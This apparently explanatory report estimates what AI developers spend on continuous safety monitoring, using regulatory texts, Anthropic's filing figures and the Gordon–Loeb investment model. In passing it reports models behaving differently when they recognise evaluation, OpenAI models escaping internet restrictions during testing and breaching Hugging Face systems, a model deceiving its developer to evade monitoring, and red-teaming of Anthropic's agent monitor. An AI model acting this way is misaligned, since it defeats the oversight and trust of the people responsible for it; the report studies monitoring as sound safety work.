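# Forecasting what AI developers will spend on continuous safety monitoring

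## What is being forecast and what the forecaster needs to know

Continuous monitoring is the work an AI developer does on a system already in use: watching how people use it and how it behaves, re-testing it, and investigating the findings. A developer is a company that builds a model and offers it to others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A deployer is a company that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. The forecaster estimates how many dollars a developer will spend on monitoring in a given year, and how much that amount would change if the law, the insurance market or the developer's customers changed.

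A forecaster has to estimate spending developer by developer, because there are too few companies for an industry average to mean much. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will fall under it.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, developers test a model under controlled conditions by giving it sets of questions and tasks and asking people to attack it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement made after a system goes into at least partial working operation. They say earlier tests cannot replace monitoring because a model can give different outputs to the same input and because real users produce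 situations that no laboratory sets up. Researchers have also found that some models recognise when they are being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

NIST's definition covers six kinds of monitoring: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, how well it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. A forecaster of safety spending should leave out most of the spending on keeping the service up. Developers pay engineers to do that whether or not they worry about safety, and the cost could easily far exceed that of the other five kinds.

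Other companies also pay for some monitoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring draws on: data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on usage within particular applications, and records of incidents and harm. Deployers hold much of the application data, and the developer's total should exclude what they spend collecting it. The total should include spending on monitoring systems that the developer runs only for its own staff, because those systems are also in use and can do damage outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

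### What the money buys

The budget has five main items, and each grows for its own reason.

The first part of monitoring is automated checks on traffic, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes as layered. Fast filters and classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) screen requests and answers as they pass. Slower classifiers that use more computing power re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that no single exchange reveals. The fast layer runs on live traffic, so its cost should rise roughly with use of the product.

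Developers also repeat their evaluations on models already in service. Under the European Commission's code, they should run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training or a widening of access, and a deeper assessment if the results warrant it. The cost of this testing rises with the number of model versions and the length of the tests. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that long tasks for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, particularly strain resources.

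Investigation staff are the third item, because alerts need people to sort them. More sensitive filters produce more false alarms, and each alarm takes up someone's time. Automation also misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, and not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers a wider class of events than serious harm, but it explains why developers pay for reporting channels and for bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Of the eleven developers whose published safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues compared, eight explicitly mention bug bounties. Six clearly describe monitoring of outputs, and the other five are vague about it. (The frameworks show what companies say in public, and their internal practice may be fuller.)

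Incident response covers containing the damage, finding the cause and reporting to the authorities. Under the European Commission's code, a developer has two days to report that its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company can't meet a two-day deadline with people it hires after the incident, so it has to pay for much of this capacity even in years without incidents.

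The cost of the fifth item, outside auditors, is the hardest to estimate. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR placed one staff member with Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, and that person found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, and at the third a lead auditor stays for several years with many subcontractors. An arrangement like that could cost a hundred times as much as three weeks of one person's time. Illinois law will soon set a minimum for some developers. The state will require an annual independent audit from January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers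 of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer may also have to sell a slightly weaker or slower model because its reasoning is easier to monitor. Researchers whom Rao and colleagues quote call this a "monitorability tax". A forecast of spending will miss it because nobody bills the developer for it, although managers may mind it more than the auditors' fees.

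### Why the cost comes back every year

A safety check applies only to the model, users and attackers that existed when the developer ran it. The European Commission's code lists events that can undermine an earlier assessment. The developer causes some of them by training the model further after release, giving it access to new tools or letting it use more computing power per answer. Others happen outside the company, such as when customers build the model into new products, a similar model is involved in an accident, or researchers devise a better test that exposes weaknesses in the old one. Because of these outside events, a developer would still have to keep checking its model even if it never changed it.

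How quickly a safety check goes out of date is disputed, and the published intervals range from three months to a year. Under the code, developers should update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance where the model has not changed. Anthropic's page about its own practices, last updated in July 2026, gives an interval of three to six months for its risk reports. In Illinois, the requirement is a yearly audit. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on the right frequency, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A developer that moves from yearly to quarterly re-testing could pay up to four times as much for that item, even if the underlying danger has not changed.

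### Expected loss and the point where spending stops

A developer weighs these costs against the losses that monitoring prevents. Expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Consider a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year. Without monitoring, it faces a 20% chance each year of a serious incident, which would cost the developer $2 billion and others $6 billion.

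- Expected loss to the developer: 20% × $2 billion = $400 million a year.
- Expected loss to everyone: 20% × $8 billion = $1.6 billion a year.

The $2 billion is the private loss, the part of the harm that the developer pays for through lost business, damages and fines. The $6 billion is the external loss, which the developer does not pay for. The most that even perfect monitoring could save the developer is $400 million, or 2% of revenue.

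The sensible amount is below the ceiling because early spending usually reduces expected loss more than later spending does. A developer should keep increasing its spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. Suppose the hypothetical developer already does some monitoring, and each additional $10 million a year lowers the probability of an incident by half as much as the previous $10 million.

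| Further yearly spending | Fall in yearly probability | Saving to the developer | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 1 percentage point | $20 million | $80 million |
| Second $10 million | 0.5 points | $10 million | $40 million |
| Third $10 million | 0.25 points | $5 million | $20 million |
| Fourth $10 million | 0.125 points | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The developer stops after the second $10 million, its private optimum, because the third would save it only $5 million. The same calculation with everyone's losses counted puts the social optimum after the fourth $10 million. Total losses here are four times the private loss, but they justify only twice as much further spending because returns diminish. A forecaster who scaled the budget up by the ratio of the losses would greatly overestimate the social optimum.

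The $20 million gap between the two points is underinvestment by the social standard but not by the private one. A critic who says this developer spends too little and a finance director who denies it can both have calculated correctly, so a claim of underinvestment means little without a stated benchmark.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms deploy AI under the threat of security breaches, expresses the same distinction in symbols. If an incident has probability *p* and causes a private loss of *L* and an external loss of *e* × *L*, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *L* and society's is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. For the invented developer, *e* is 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect a large *e* for AI: many possible harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

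The forecaster therefore needs five numbers for each developer: present spending, the probability of an incident, the private loss, the external loss, and the effectiveness of spending, meaning how fast the probability falls as spending rises. Effectiveness is probably the hardest of these to find out, and the table is based on an assumed value for it.

### The order of work

A forecast can proceed in nine steps. The early steps estimate what a developer would spend if it calculated perfectly and cared only about its own losses, and the later steps correct that estimate.

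1. Measure what the developer spends now, item by item. Budgets seldom jump without a cause, so this figure anchors the rest.
2. Calculate the private optimum. The Gordon–Loeb model of 2002 does this with a smooth curve in place of the table's invented steps.
3. Adjust for what monitoring does. It can shorten an incident as well as prevent one, and it also gives the developer knowledge of faults that it might have preferred not to have.
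4. Separate out the losses that fall on others, and work out how far the private optimum lies below the social one.
5. Add customers and rivals. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses the opposite pressure, on developers who lose ground to faster rivals while they spend on safety. Which effect is stronger may vary from one developer to the next.
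6. Compare the result with how firms have behaved in cybersecurity, where they have faced a similar choice for decades. If those firms regularly spent less than the formula recommends, AI developers may do so too.
7. Read the price of insurance. A premium contains an estimate of expected loss by someone who will lose money if it is too low.
8. Apply the policies under discussion one at a time, and recalculate for each.
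9. Test the forecast by varying its inputs, and later against what the developer did spend.

### How precise the answer can be

The inputs to the forecast are rough, and even the definition of "incident" varies between laws. The EU's AI Act counts as serious only events that have led to harm. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, California's law also counts certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The same developer could have a 20% yearly chance of an incident under one definition and a very different chance under the other. Sidhu and colleagues also describe the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages, whereas aviation and epidemiology have established methods for forecasting how often things go wrong.

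Small uncertainties in the inputs can produce a large uncertainty in the expected loss, because the inputs are multiplied. If the invented developer's probability were between 10% and 30%, and its private loss between $1 billion and $4 billion, its expected private loss would be between $100 million and $1.2 billion. The European Commission's code allows risk estimates to be given as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as purely verbal grades.

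The direction of a change is easier to establish. Suppose courts made the developer pay $2 billion more of the harm from each incident. The third $10 million in the table would then save it $10 million instead of $5 million and would become worth spending. Higher private losses raise the private optimum at either end of the range, but the size of the increase depends on how effective the spending is, which the forecaster knows least about. A useful forecast therefore gives a range for the budget and includes the direction and rough size of its move under a stated change. A precise figure makes sense only for the occasional item with a known price, such as an audit the developer already has a quote for.

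## Estimating what developers spend now

The fullest public record of an AI developer's costs is Anthropic's Form S-1, the registration statement that American companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026. It covers the first half of 2026 in detail, and an amendment of November 2 added the third quarter.

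### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. Franzen (2026) lists the three largest expenses in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and subtracting them from the total gives the rest.

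| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Everything else | about $1.7 billion | 10% |

These lines sort costs by what Anthropic bought, not by purpose. The computing for a safety classifier presumably falls under the first line, and an investigator's salary under personnel. Neither Franzen nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) mentions a separate amount for safety or monitoring, though the notes to the filing, which is more than 300 pages long, could contain one. The $1.7 billion remainder can't be treated as a safety budget, because it presumably includes overheads such as rent and legal fees.

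The filing's wording may also lead readers to underestimate current spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). At that headcount, its annualized first-half personnel expenses come to about $1.2 million per employee, probably including share awards. The true figure is likely higher, because a fast-growing company would have had fewer employees in the spring. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A developer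 that bans such customers loses their business, a cost that its monitoring budget doesn't include.

The accounts also show why a percentage needs a stated denominator. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was twice its revenue; a year later it was 55% of revenue. If a developer with those accounts had spent a steady 1% of its compute bill on monitoring, that spending would have fallen from 2% of revenue to about 0.55%. OpenAI's costs also exceeded its revenue in 2025, according to accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, so 1% of costs was 2.6% of revenue.

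### Substitutes for a budget figure

Outsiders have tried to measure safety effort through things they can count: papers, people and computing power. None of the three measures monitoring directly.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated the share of three companies' publications that concerned safety. Finke used a program to collect the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each item by its title alone. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, although the 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke's main worry is that the method weights every item equally, so a short blog post counts as much as a year of work by a large team.

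Commenters on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found biases in both directions. The program missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they are on a separate site, which makes Anthropic's safety share look too low. Google DeepMind's share also looks too low because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. But all three companies publish much of their safety work and withhold most of the research that improves their leading models, which inflates safety's share at each company. This last bias is probably the largest, and nobody outside the companies can correct for it.

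Headcounts are a closer proxy for spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, estimated how many people at the leading companies work on making AI safe. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts Olson's count at about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The counts range from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI. Olson does not disclose the counting method, and Mentat points out that alignment research, adversarial testing, trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs. Only some of this work is monitoring.

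At the cost per employee derived from Anthropic's accounts, 373 people would cost about $450 million a year across the four companies. But personnel made up only 19% of Anthropic's expenses, so 3.4% of staff would correspond to about 0.6% of total costs. The count leaves out computing and engineers who spend one day a week on safeguards. The percentage can also fall while the safety team stays the same size, if the company hires many salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

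The best-known compute figure is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (announcement preserved by Longterm Wiki). The pledge was to Superalignment, a new research team whose task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge and that its managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity. A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, and OpenAI had dissolved the team by May 2024.

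The gap between 20% and 1–2% may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023. If its total capacity then grew fivefold, the promised computing would have been only 4% of the new total. The two percentages are comparable only if they are shares of the same total, and the summary of the New Yorker's findings does not specify the total it used. The rejected requests that Fortune described still suggest a real shortfall, though its size is unclear. A forecaster should treat a pledge as weak evidence of spending until someone reports what the company delivered.

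OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a more useful number for monitoring. It describes an internal model that reads a written safety policy and judges content against it. This kind of checking took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The share in an ordinary month is probably well below that, because OpenAI says it often starts a new product with stricter policies and heavier checking, then adjusts as it learns what the risks are.

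Research spending can be a very poor guide to monitoring spending. The Superalignment figures suggest that OpenAI's long-term safety research got perhaps 1–2% of compute in 2023 and 2024, while by 2025 its live checks on some products were using up to 16%. The dates differ, and the denominators probably do too, but a forecaster who had used the first figure to predict the second could have been wrong by a factor of ten. The cost of checking traffic rises with every exchange, while the cost of a research project doesn't depend on how many people use a product. Much safety research also concerns future models, and the people who sort alerts seldom publish papers.

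For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. One indicator, "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", is among four under the heading of existential safety, which the panel graded as a whole: D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind, and F for the other six. Other headings also include relevant evidence, such as bug bounties under risk assessment and incident reporting under information sharing. The grades can't be converted into dollars, because they don't isolate monitoring and because a company could spend a lot badly and get a poor grade. They are some help in ranking developers by likely spending. Without better information, it seems reasonable to place a company with an F and no evidence of a meaningful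 safety team towards the low end of any range.

### Building the estimate from its parts

The alternative is to add up the items in the budget:

*M* = *f* × *V* × *k* + *E* + *S* + *A*

Here *M* is yearly monitoring spending, *f* is the share of traffic that the developer checks, *V* is the yearly number of exchanges between users and models, and *k* is the cost of one check. *E* is the cost of repeating evaluations, *S* is the cost of staff for investigation and incident response, and *A* is the cost of outside auditors and bug bounties. If a developer checks traffic in several layers, the first term, *fVk*, appears once for each layer.

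Developers seldom publish *V* or *k*, but a little algebra makes the problem easier. If answering one exchange costs *c*, then the developer's bill for running its models is *C* = *V* × *c*, and

*f* × *V* × *k* = *f* × (*k* / *c*) × *C*

The forecaster can now estimate monitoring spending from the bill for running models, the share of traffic checked, and the cost of a check relative to the cost of an answer. The bill is easier to estimate than the number of exchanges because a company's accounts at least give an upper limit for it.

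If the invented developer with revenue of $20 billion spends the same share of revenue on compute as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, its compute costs $11 billion a year. We assume that $5 billion of this runs models already in use, for customers and the developer's own staff, and that the rest goes to training and research. We also assume a trillion exchanges a year, so each answer costs half a cent on average. Only the compute ratio and the $1.2 million per employee come from published accounts. We had to assume the other inputs because developers have published almost no unit costs for their safeguards.

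| Item | Illustrative calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check on all traffic | 1 trillion exchanges × 0.0025 cents | $25 million |
| Slow check on 1% of traffic | 10 billion exchanges × 0.25 cents | $25 million |
| Repeated evaluations | 4 model versions × 4 rounds × $500,000 | $8 million |
| Investigation and response staff | 30 people × $1.2 million | $36 million |
| Outside auditors and bug bounties | 4 person-years × $1.2 million, plus $1.2 million | $6 million |
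| Total | | $100 million |

The total is 0.5% of revenue and about 0.9% of the compute bill. Half of that total goes to checking traffic. The audit item covers far more work than METR's three-week assessment of Anthropic, which would cost about $70,000 at the same rate. An audit may also cost the developer more than the fee, since some of Anthropic's contracts with outside evaluators expose it to uncapped liability for certain third-party claims.

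The split between a fast and a slow check follows what developers already do. OpenAI layers its checks this way in areas such as biology and self-harm, because its slow reasoning model takes too much time and computing to run on everything. Running the slow check on every exchange instead would cost the invented developer in the example $2.5 billion a year, or 12.5% of its revenue.

### Which input matters most

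Changing one input at a time while holding the others at their starting values shows where better information would help. The ranges are again illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic given the slow check | 1% | 0.2% to 10% | $80 million to $325 million |
| Number of monitoring staff | 30 | 15 to 100 | $82 million to $184 million |
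| Slow check, relative to the cost of an answer | 50% | 10% to 200% | $80 million to $175 million |
| Fast check, relative to the cost of an answer | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2% | $80 million to $175 million |
| Rounds of evaluation a year | 4 | 1 to 12 | $94 million to $116 million |
| Outside auditors, in person-years | 4 | 1 to 20 | $96 million to $119 million |

The share of traffic that gets the slow check affects the total most, partly because it can vary so widely. Doubling it from 1% to 2% adds only $25 million, less than the $36 million from doubling the staff. But a developer can raise the share tenfold in an afternoon by making its first filter more sensitive or adding a subject to the list, while hiring 270 investigators would take much longer. The share also multiplies the cost of the slow check, so raising both can add more to the total than the table suggests. With 10% of traffic checked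 at twice the cost of an answer, the slow layer alone would cost $1 billion.

OpenAI's 16% is a useful test of the upper end. If it means 16% of the computing that runs a product, the invented developer would spend $800 million a year on checks, which in the example corresponds to a slow check on about 31% of traffic. If it means 16% of all compute, including training, the developer would spend $1.76 billion. Even the lower figure is twice the $400 million the developer expects to lose each year without any monitoring. A developer concerned only with its own losses would not spend at that rate all year, though it might for the first weeks of a risky launch, when it knows least about what users will try.

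The headcount method puts spending at 0.6% of costs, similar to the bottom-up estimate of 0.5% of revenue. This agreement is very weak evidence for either figure, because half of the bottom-up figure is computing, which the headcount omits, and many of the people in the headcount do research, which the bottom-up figure omits. Other values for the assumed inputs would also have been equally justified. For a developer of this size, a range of perhaps $80 million to $325 million is a better starting point than $100 million.

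### Carrying the estimate into next year

Monitoring costs will grow at different rates. The cost of checking traffic should rise with usage, while staff numbers depend on hiring plans and audits depend on contracts or legal deadlines. A forecast that scaled Anthropic's whole monitoring budget with revenue would have been badly wrong in 2026, because it would have implied twelve times as many investigators in the third quarter as a year earlier.

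Revenue is an imperfect guide even to traffic, because prices change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A developer that halves its prices still has to check each exchange, so the cost of checks rises as a share of revenue unless computing gets cheaper at the same rate.

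Compute can also become more expensive for a while. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than capacity it had booked years ahead. When a developer is short of capacity, a safety check either runs on this expensive compute or displaces an answer that a customer would have paid for. A forecaster who uses the average cost of compute will then underestimate what checks cost the developer, and may be surprised when the developer cuts back the slow check first.

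## Calculating the amount that pays for the developer

An estimate based on traffic and staff put the invented developer's monitoring at between $80 million and $325 million a year. Whether that amount is sensible depends on how much loss it prevents. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the standard way to calculate how much to spend. Their model describes a firm protecting a set of data, such as a customer list, but they noted that it could also help with other assets.

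### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model needs four symbols:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- *L* is the loss from a breach.
- *z* is the amount the firm spends.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach that remains after the firm has spent *z*.

Gordon and Loeb also reduce *L* to account for the chance that nobody attacks. For the invented developer, it is simpler to make *v* the overall probability of the loss, which is 20%. Then *L* is the private loss of $2 billion, and *vL* is the expected private loss of $400 million.

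The model makes three assumptions about *S*:

1. *S*(*z*, 0) = 0. A system that nobody can breach stays that way, whatever the firm spends.
2. *S*(0, *v*) = *v*. Spending nothing leaves the probability where it was.
3. *S* falls as *z* rises, but more and more slowly, and it approaches zero without reaching it.

The third assumption matters most because it implies that even the first dollar buys some protection, with no fixed cost to pay first. Gordon and Loeb defend this by treating *z* as an addition to the firm's existing security. They also assume a risk-neutral firm, for which a 20% chance of losing $2 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $400 million.

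The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

This is largest where its slope is zero, which gives the first-order condition:

−(∂*S*/∂*z*) × *L* = 1

In words, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar. The hypothetical developer followed this rule when it stopped spending after its second $10 million.

To get a number out of this condition, the forecaster has to choose a curve. Gordon and Loeb used two:

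- Power form: *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
- Exponential form: *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

The parameters alpha (α) and beta (β) measure how effective spending is. In the power form with β = 1, spending 1/α halves the probability of an incident, and each further halving costs twice as much as the last. In the exponential form, every halving costs the same. The power form is more common, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* applies it to AI providers.

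### The invented developer's private optimum

The power form has an exact solution. Its slope turns the first-order condition into

αβ*vL* / (α*z* + 1)^(1+β) = 1

Multiplying out, taking the root and rearranging gives the best spending, *z*∗:

*z*∗ = [(αβ*vL*)^(1/(1+β)) − 1] / α

If αβ*vL* is 1 or less, the first dollar saves no more than a dollar and the best spending is zero.

Suppose β = 1 and α = 0.05 per $ million, so that $20 million a year halves the invented developer's risk. These values are illustrative, like the rest of the example. Then αβ*vL* is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the first dollar saves $20. The square root of 20 is 4.47, and

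*z*∗ = (4.47 − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $69 million a year

The probability of an incident falls from 20% to 20% / 4.47, or about 4.5%, and the expected private loss falls from $400 million to $89 million. Adding the $69 million spent on monitoring brings the developer's total cost to $159 million, $241 million less than with no monitoring. The monitoring budget is 0.35% of revenue.

The choice of curve affects the remaining probability of an incident more than it affects the budget. If the first $20 million still halves the risk but the curve is exponential, the best budget is $76 million and the remaining probability is 1.4%. A forecaster who chose the wrong curve could therefore predict spending quite well but be wrong by a factor of three about how often incidents happen.

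Monitoring can't prevent every incident, and Gordon and Loeb show how to set aside the part of the probability that spending can't reduce. If that part is 5 percentage points of the invented developer's 20, the formula applies to the other 15 and the best budget falls to $57 million. A developer also needs some things before it can catch anything, such as a logging system and a round-the-clock rota. Their fixed cost adds to total spending but doesn't change *z*∗. If it were more than $241 million, though, the developer would do better with no monitoring.

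### Why better monitoring can mean a smaller budget

Different values of α change the answer in a way that may seem odd. The other inputs here are the same as before.

| α, per $ million | Spending that halves the risk | Best budget | Remaining probability | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | $400 million | zero | 20% | $400 million |
| 0.005 | $200 million | $83 million | 14.1% | $366 million |
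| 0.01 | $100 million | $100 million | 10% | $300 million |
| 0.02 | $50 million | $91 million | 7.1% | $233 million |
| 0.05 | $20 million | $69 million | 4.5% | $159 million |
| 0.2 | $5 million | $40 million | 2.2% | $84 million |

When monitoring is very ineffective, the developer spends nothing because even the first dollar wouldn't pay for itself. As monitoring becomes more effective, more dollars pay for themselves and the budget grows. Beyond α = 0.01 the budget shrinks, because a small sum removes most of the danger and further spending would save little. The developer's total cost falls with each row of the table, so the developer always benefits from better monitoring.

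A low budget can mean either that monitoring works very badly or that it works very well. The invented developer would spend about $40 million whether α were 0.2 or a little over 0.003, but the remaining probability would be about 2% in the first case and 18% in the second. A technical advance, such as a cheaper and more accurate classifier, could therefore lower a developer's spending even if the developer cared about safety as much as before.

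With the exponential form, though never with the power form, spending can also fall as vulnerability rises, because a given sum achieves very little when *v* is close to 1. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a loss of $400,000 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, protection is worth buying only if *v* is between about 10% and 70%. They also describe a firm that is trying to sell a business unit, where the news can leak from so many places that watching employees and business contacts may cost more than it saves. A developer that lets anyone download its model may be in a similar position, since it can't see most of the model's use.

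### The 37% ceiling

The model's best-known result is that the best budget never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, where *e* is the mathematical constant equal to about 2.718. For the invented developer, that limit would be $147 million.

For the power form, the proof starts by dividing *z*∗ by *vL*. If *x* stands for α*vL*, the budget as a share of expected loss is

[(β*x*)^(1/(1+β)) − 1] / *x*

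With β = 1 this is (√*x* − 1) / *x*, which is largest at *x* = 4, where it equals one quarter. That is why the ceiling is 25% in the example, and why the budget peaked at $100 million in the table. For other values of β, the largest possible share is

[β / (1+β)]^(1+β)

This is 30% for β = 2, 32% for β = 3 and 35% for β = 10, and it approaches 1/*e* as β grows. For the exponential form, the share is (ln *x*) / *x*, where *x* is now −α*vL* ln *v*. It reaches a maximum of 1/*e* at *x* = *e*.

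Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every curve that met their assumptions. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found a condition that guarantees it: the curve must be log-convex. This means that each further dollar cuts the remaining probability by a percentage that stays the same or gets smaller, never larger. Both of the original curves qualify. According to Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, the mathematician Baryshnikov reached the same result independently. The proof is short enough to give in words and a little algebra:

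1. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best budget. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it cuts the remaining loss by the fraction 1/*R*.
2. Under the condition, every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction. The loss before any spending, *vL*, must therefore have been at least *R* × *e*^(*z*∗/*R*).
3. Write *u* for *z*∗/*R*. Then *z*∗ = *uR*, which is at most *vL* × *u* × *e*^(−*u*).
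4. The quantity *u* × *e*^(−*u*) is never greater than 1/*e*, so *z*∗ is never greater than *vL*/*e*.

This result correctly caps spending at 37% of expected losses for log-convex curves, but readers often treat the cap as a target. Gordon and Loeb still promote it as a guide to budgeting. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes their new paper with Lei Zhou, which recommends budgets generally capped at 37% of expected losses. A budget of 37% would usually be too high, because that share is best only at one particular level of effectiveness. With α = 0.05 and β = 1, a developer that spent the full $147 million would have a total cost of $195 million, $36 million more than at the optimum. A developer for which 37% is the best share also has rather poor monitoring, since it is left with 37% of its original risk.

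A forecaster can still treat a spending estimate above the ceiling as a sign that the calculation is missing something. The invented developer's estimated spending is as high as $325 million, more than twice its ceiling of $147 million. Even the central estimate of $100 million is above the private optimum of $69 million, and with β = 1 it would be optimal only if α were exactly 0.01. A real developer with these figures might expect larger losses than the forecaster assumed. At α = 0.05, an expected private loss of $720 million would make $100 million the best budget. The developer might also be responding to laws or customers, or the curve might have a different shape.

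### Curves that break the ceiling

In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that some curves do break the ceiling. The counterexample starts from a measure that removes the danger completely once the firm spends an amount *b*:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for *z* below *b*, and zero from there on

Suppose the invented developer could remove all risk for $400 million, and *k* is just above 2. Its best budget is then close to $200 million, half of its expected loss, and the remaining probability is about 5%. A curve that reaches zero breaks the third assumption, but Willemson fixes this by replacing the far end with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. This doesn't change the best budget, which lies well before the tail.

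Willemson then drops the requirement that the second derivative of *S* be continuous. This allows *k* to fall towards 1, and the best budget can then come arbitrarily close to 100% of the expected loss. When *k* is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar buys nearly as much safety as the last. If $390 million would remove a danger with an expected loss of $400 million, and half the money would remove only half the danger, the developer should spend the full $390 million.

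Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, tried S-shaped curves, on which early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and returns then diminish. These curves seem realistic for some kinds of monitoring. For example, a filter that produces alerts and the people who investigate them are of little use without each other. Lelarge's condition fails in such cases because some later dollars cut the risk by a larger percentage than earlier ones did. Lelarge justifies the condition by imagining that a firm buys independent protections in order of value for money. Overlap between protections is less of a problem because it makes later spending less effective, which the condition allows.

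The results can be very different if the curve is S-shaped. Suppose the remaining probability is 20% / (1 + (*z*/100)^4), where *z* is spending in millions of dollars, so that spending $100 million halves the risk. The first $20 million lowers the yearly probability only from 20% to 19.97%, and a developer that judged monitoring by that reduction would give up. Yet the best budget is about $166 million, or 41% of the expected loss.

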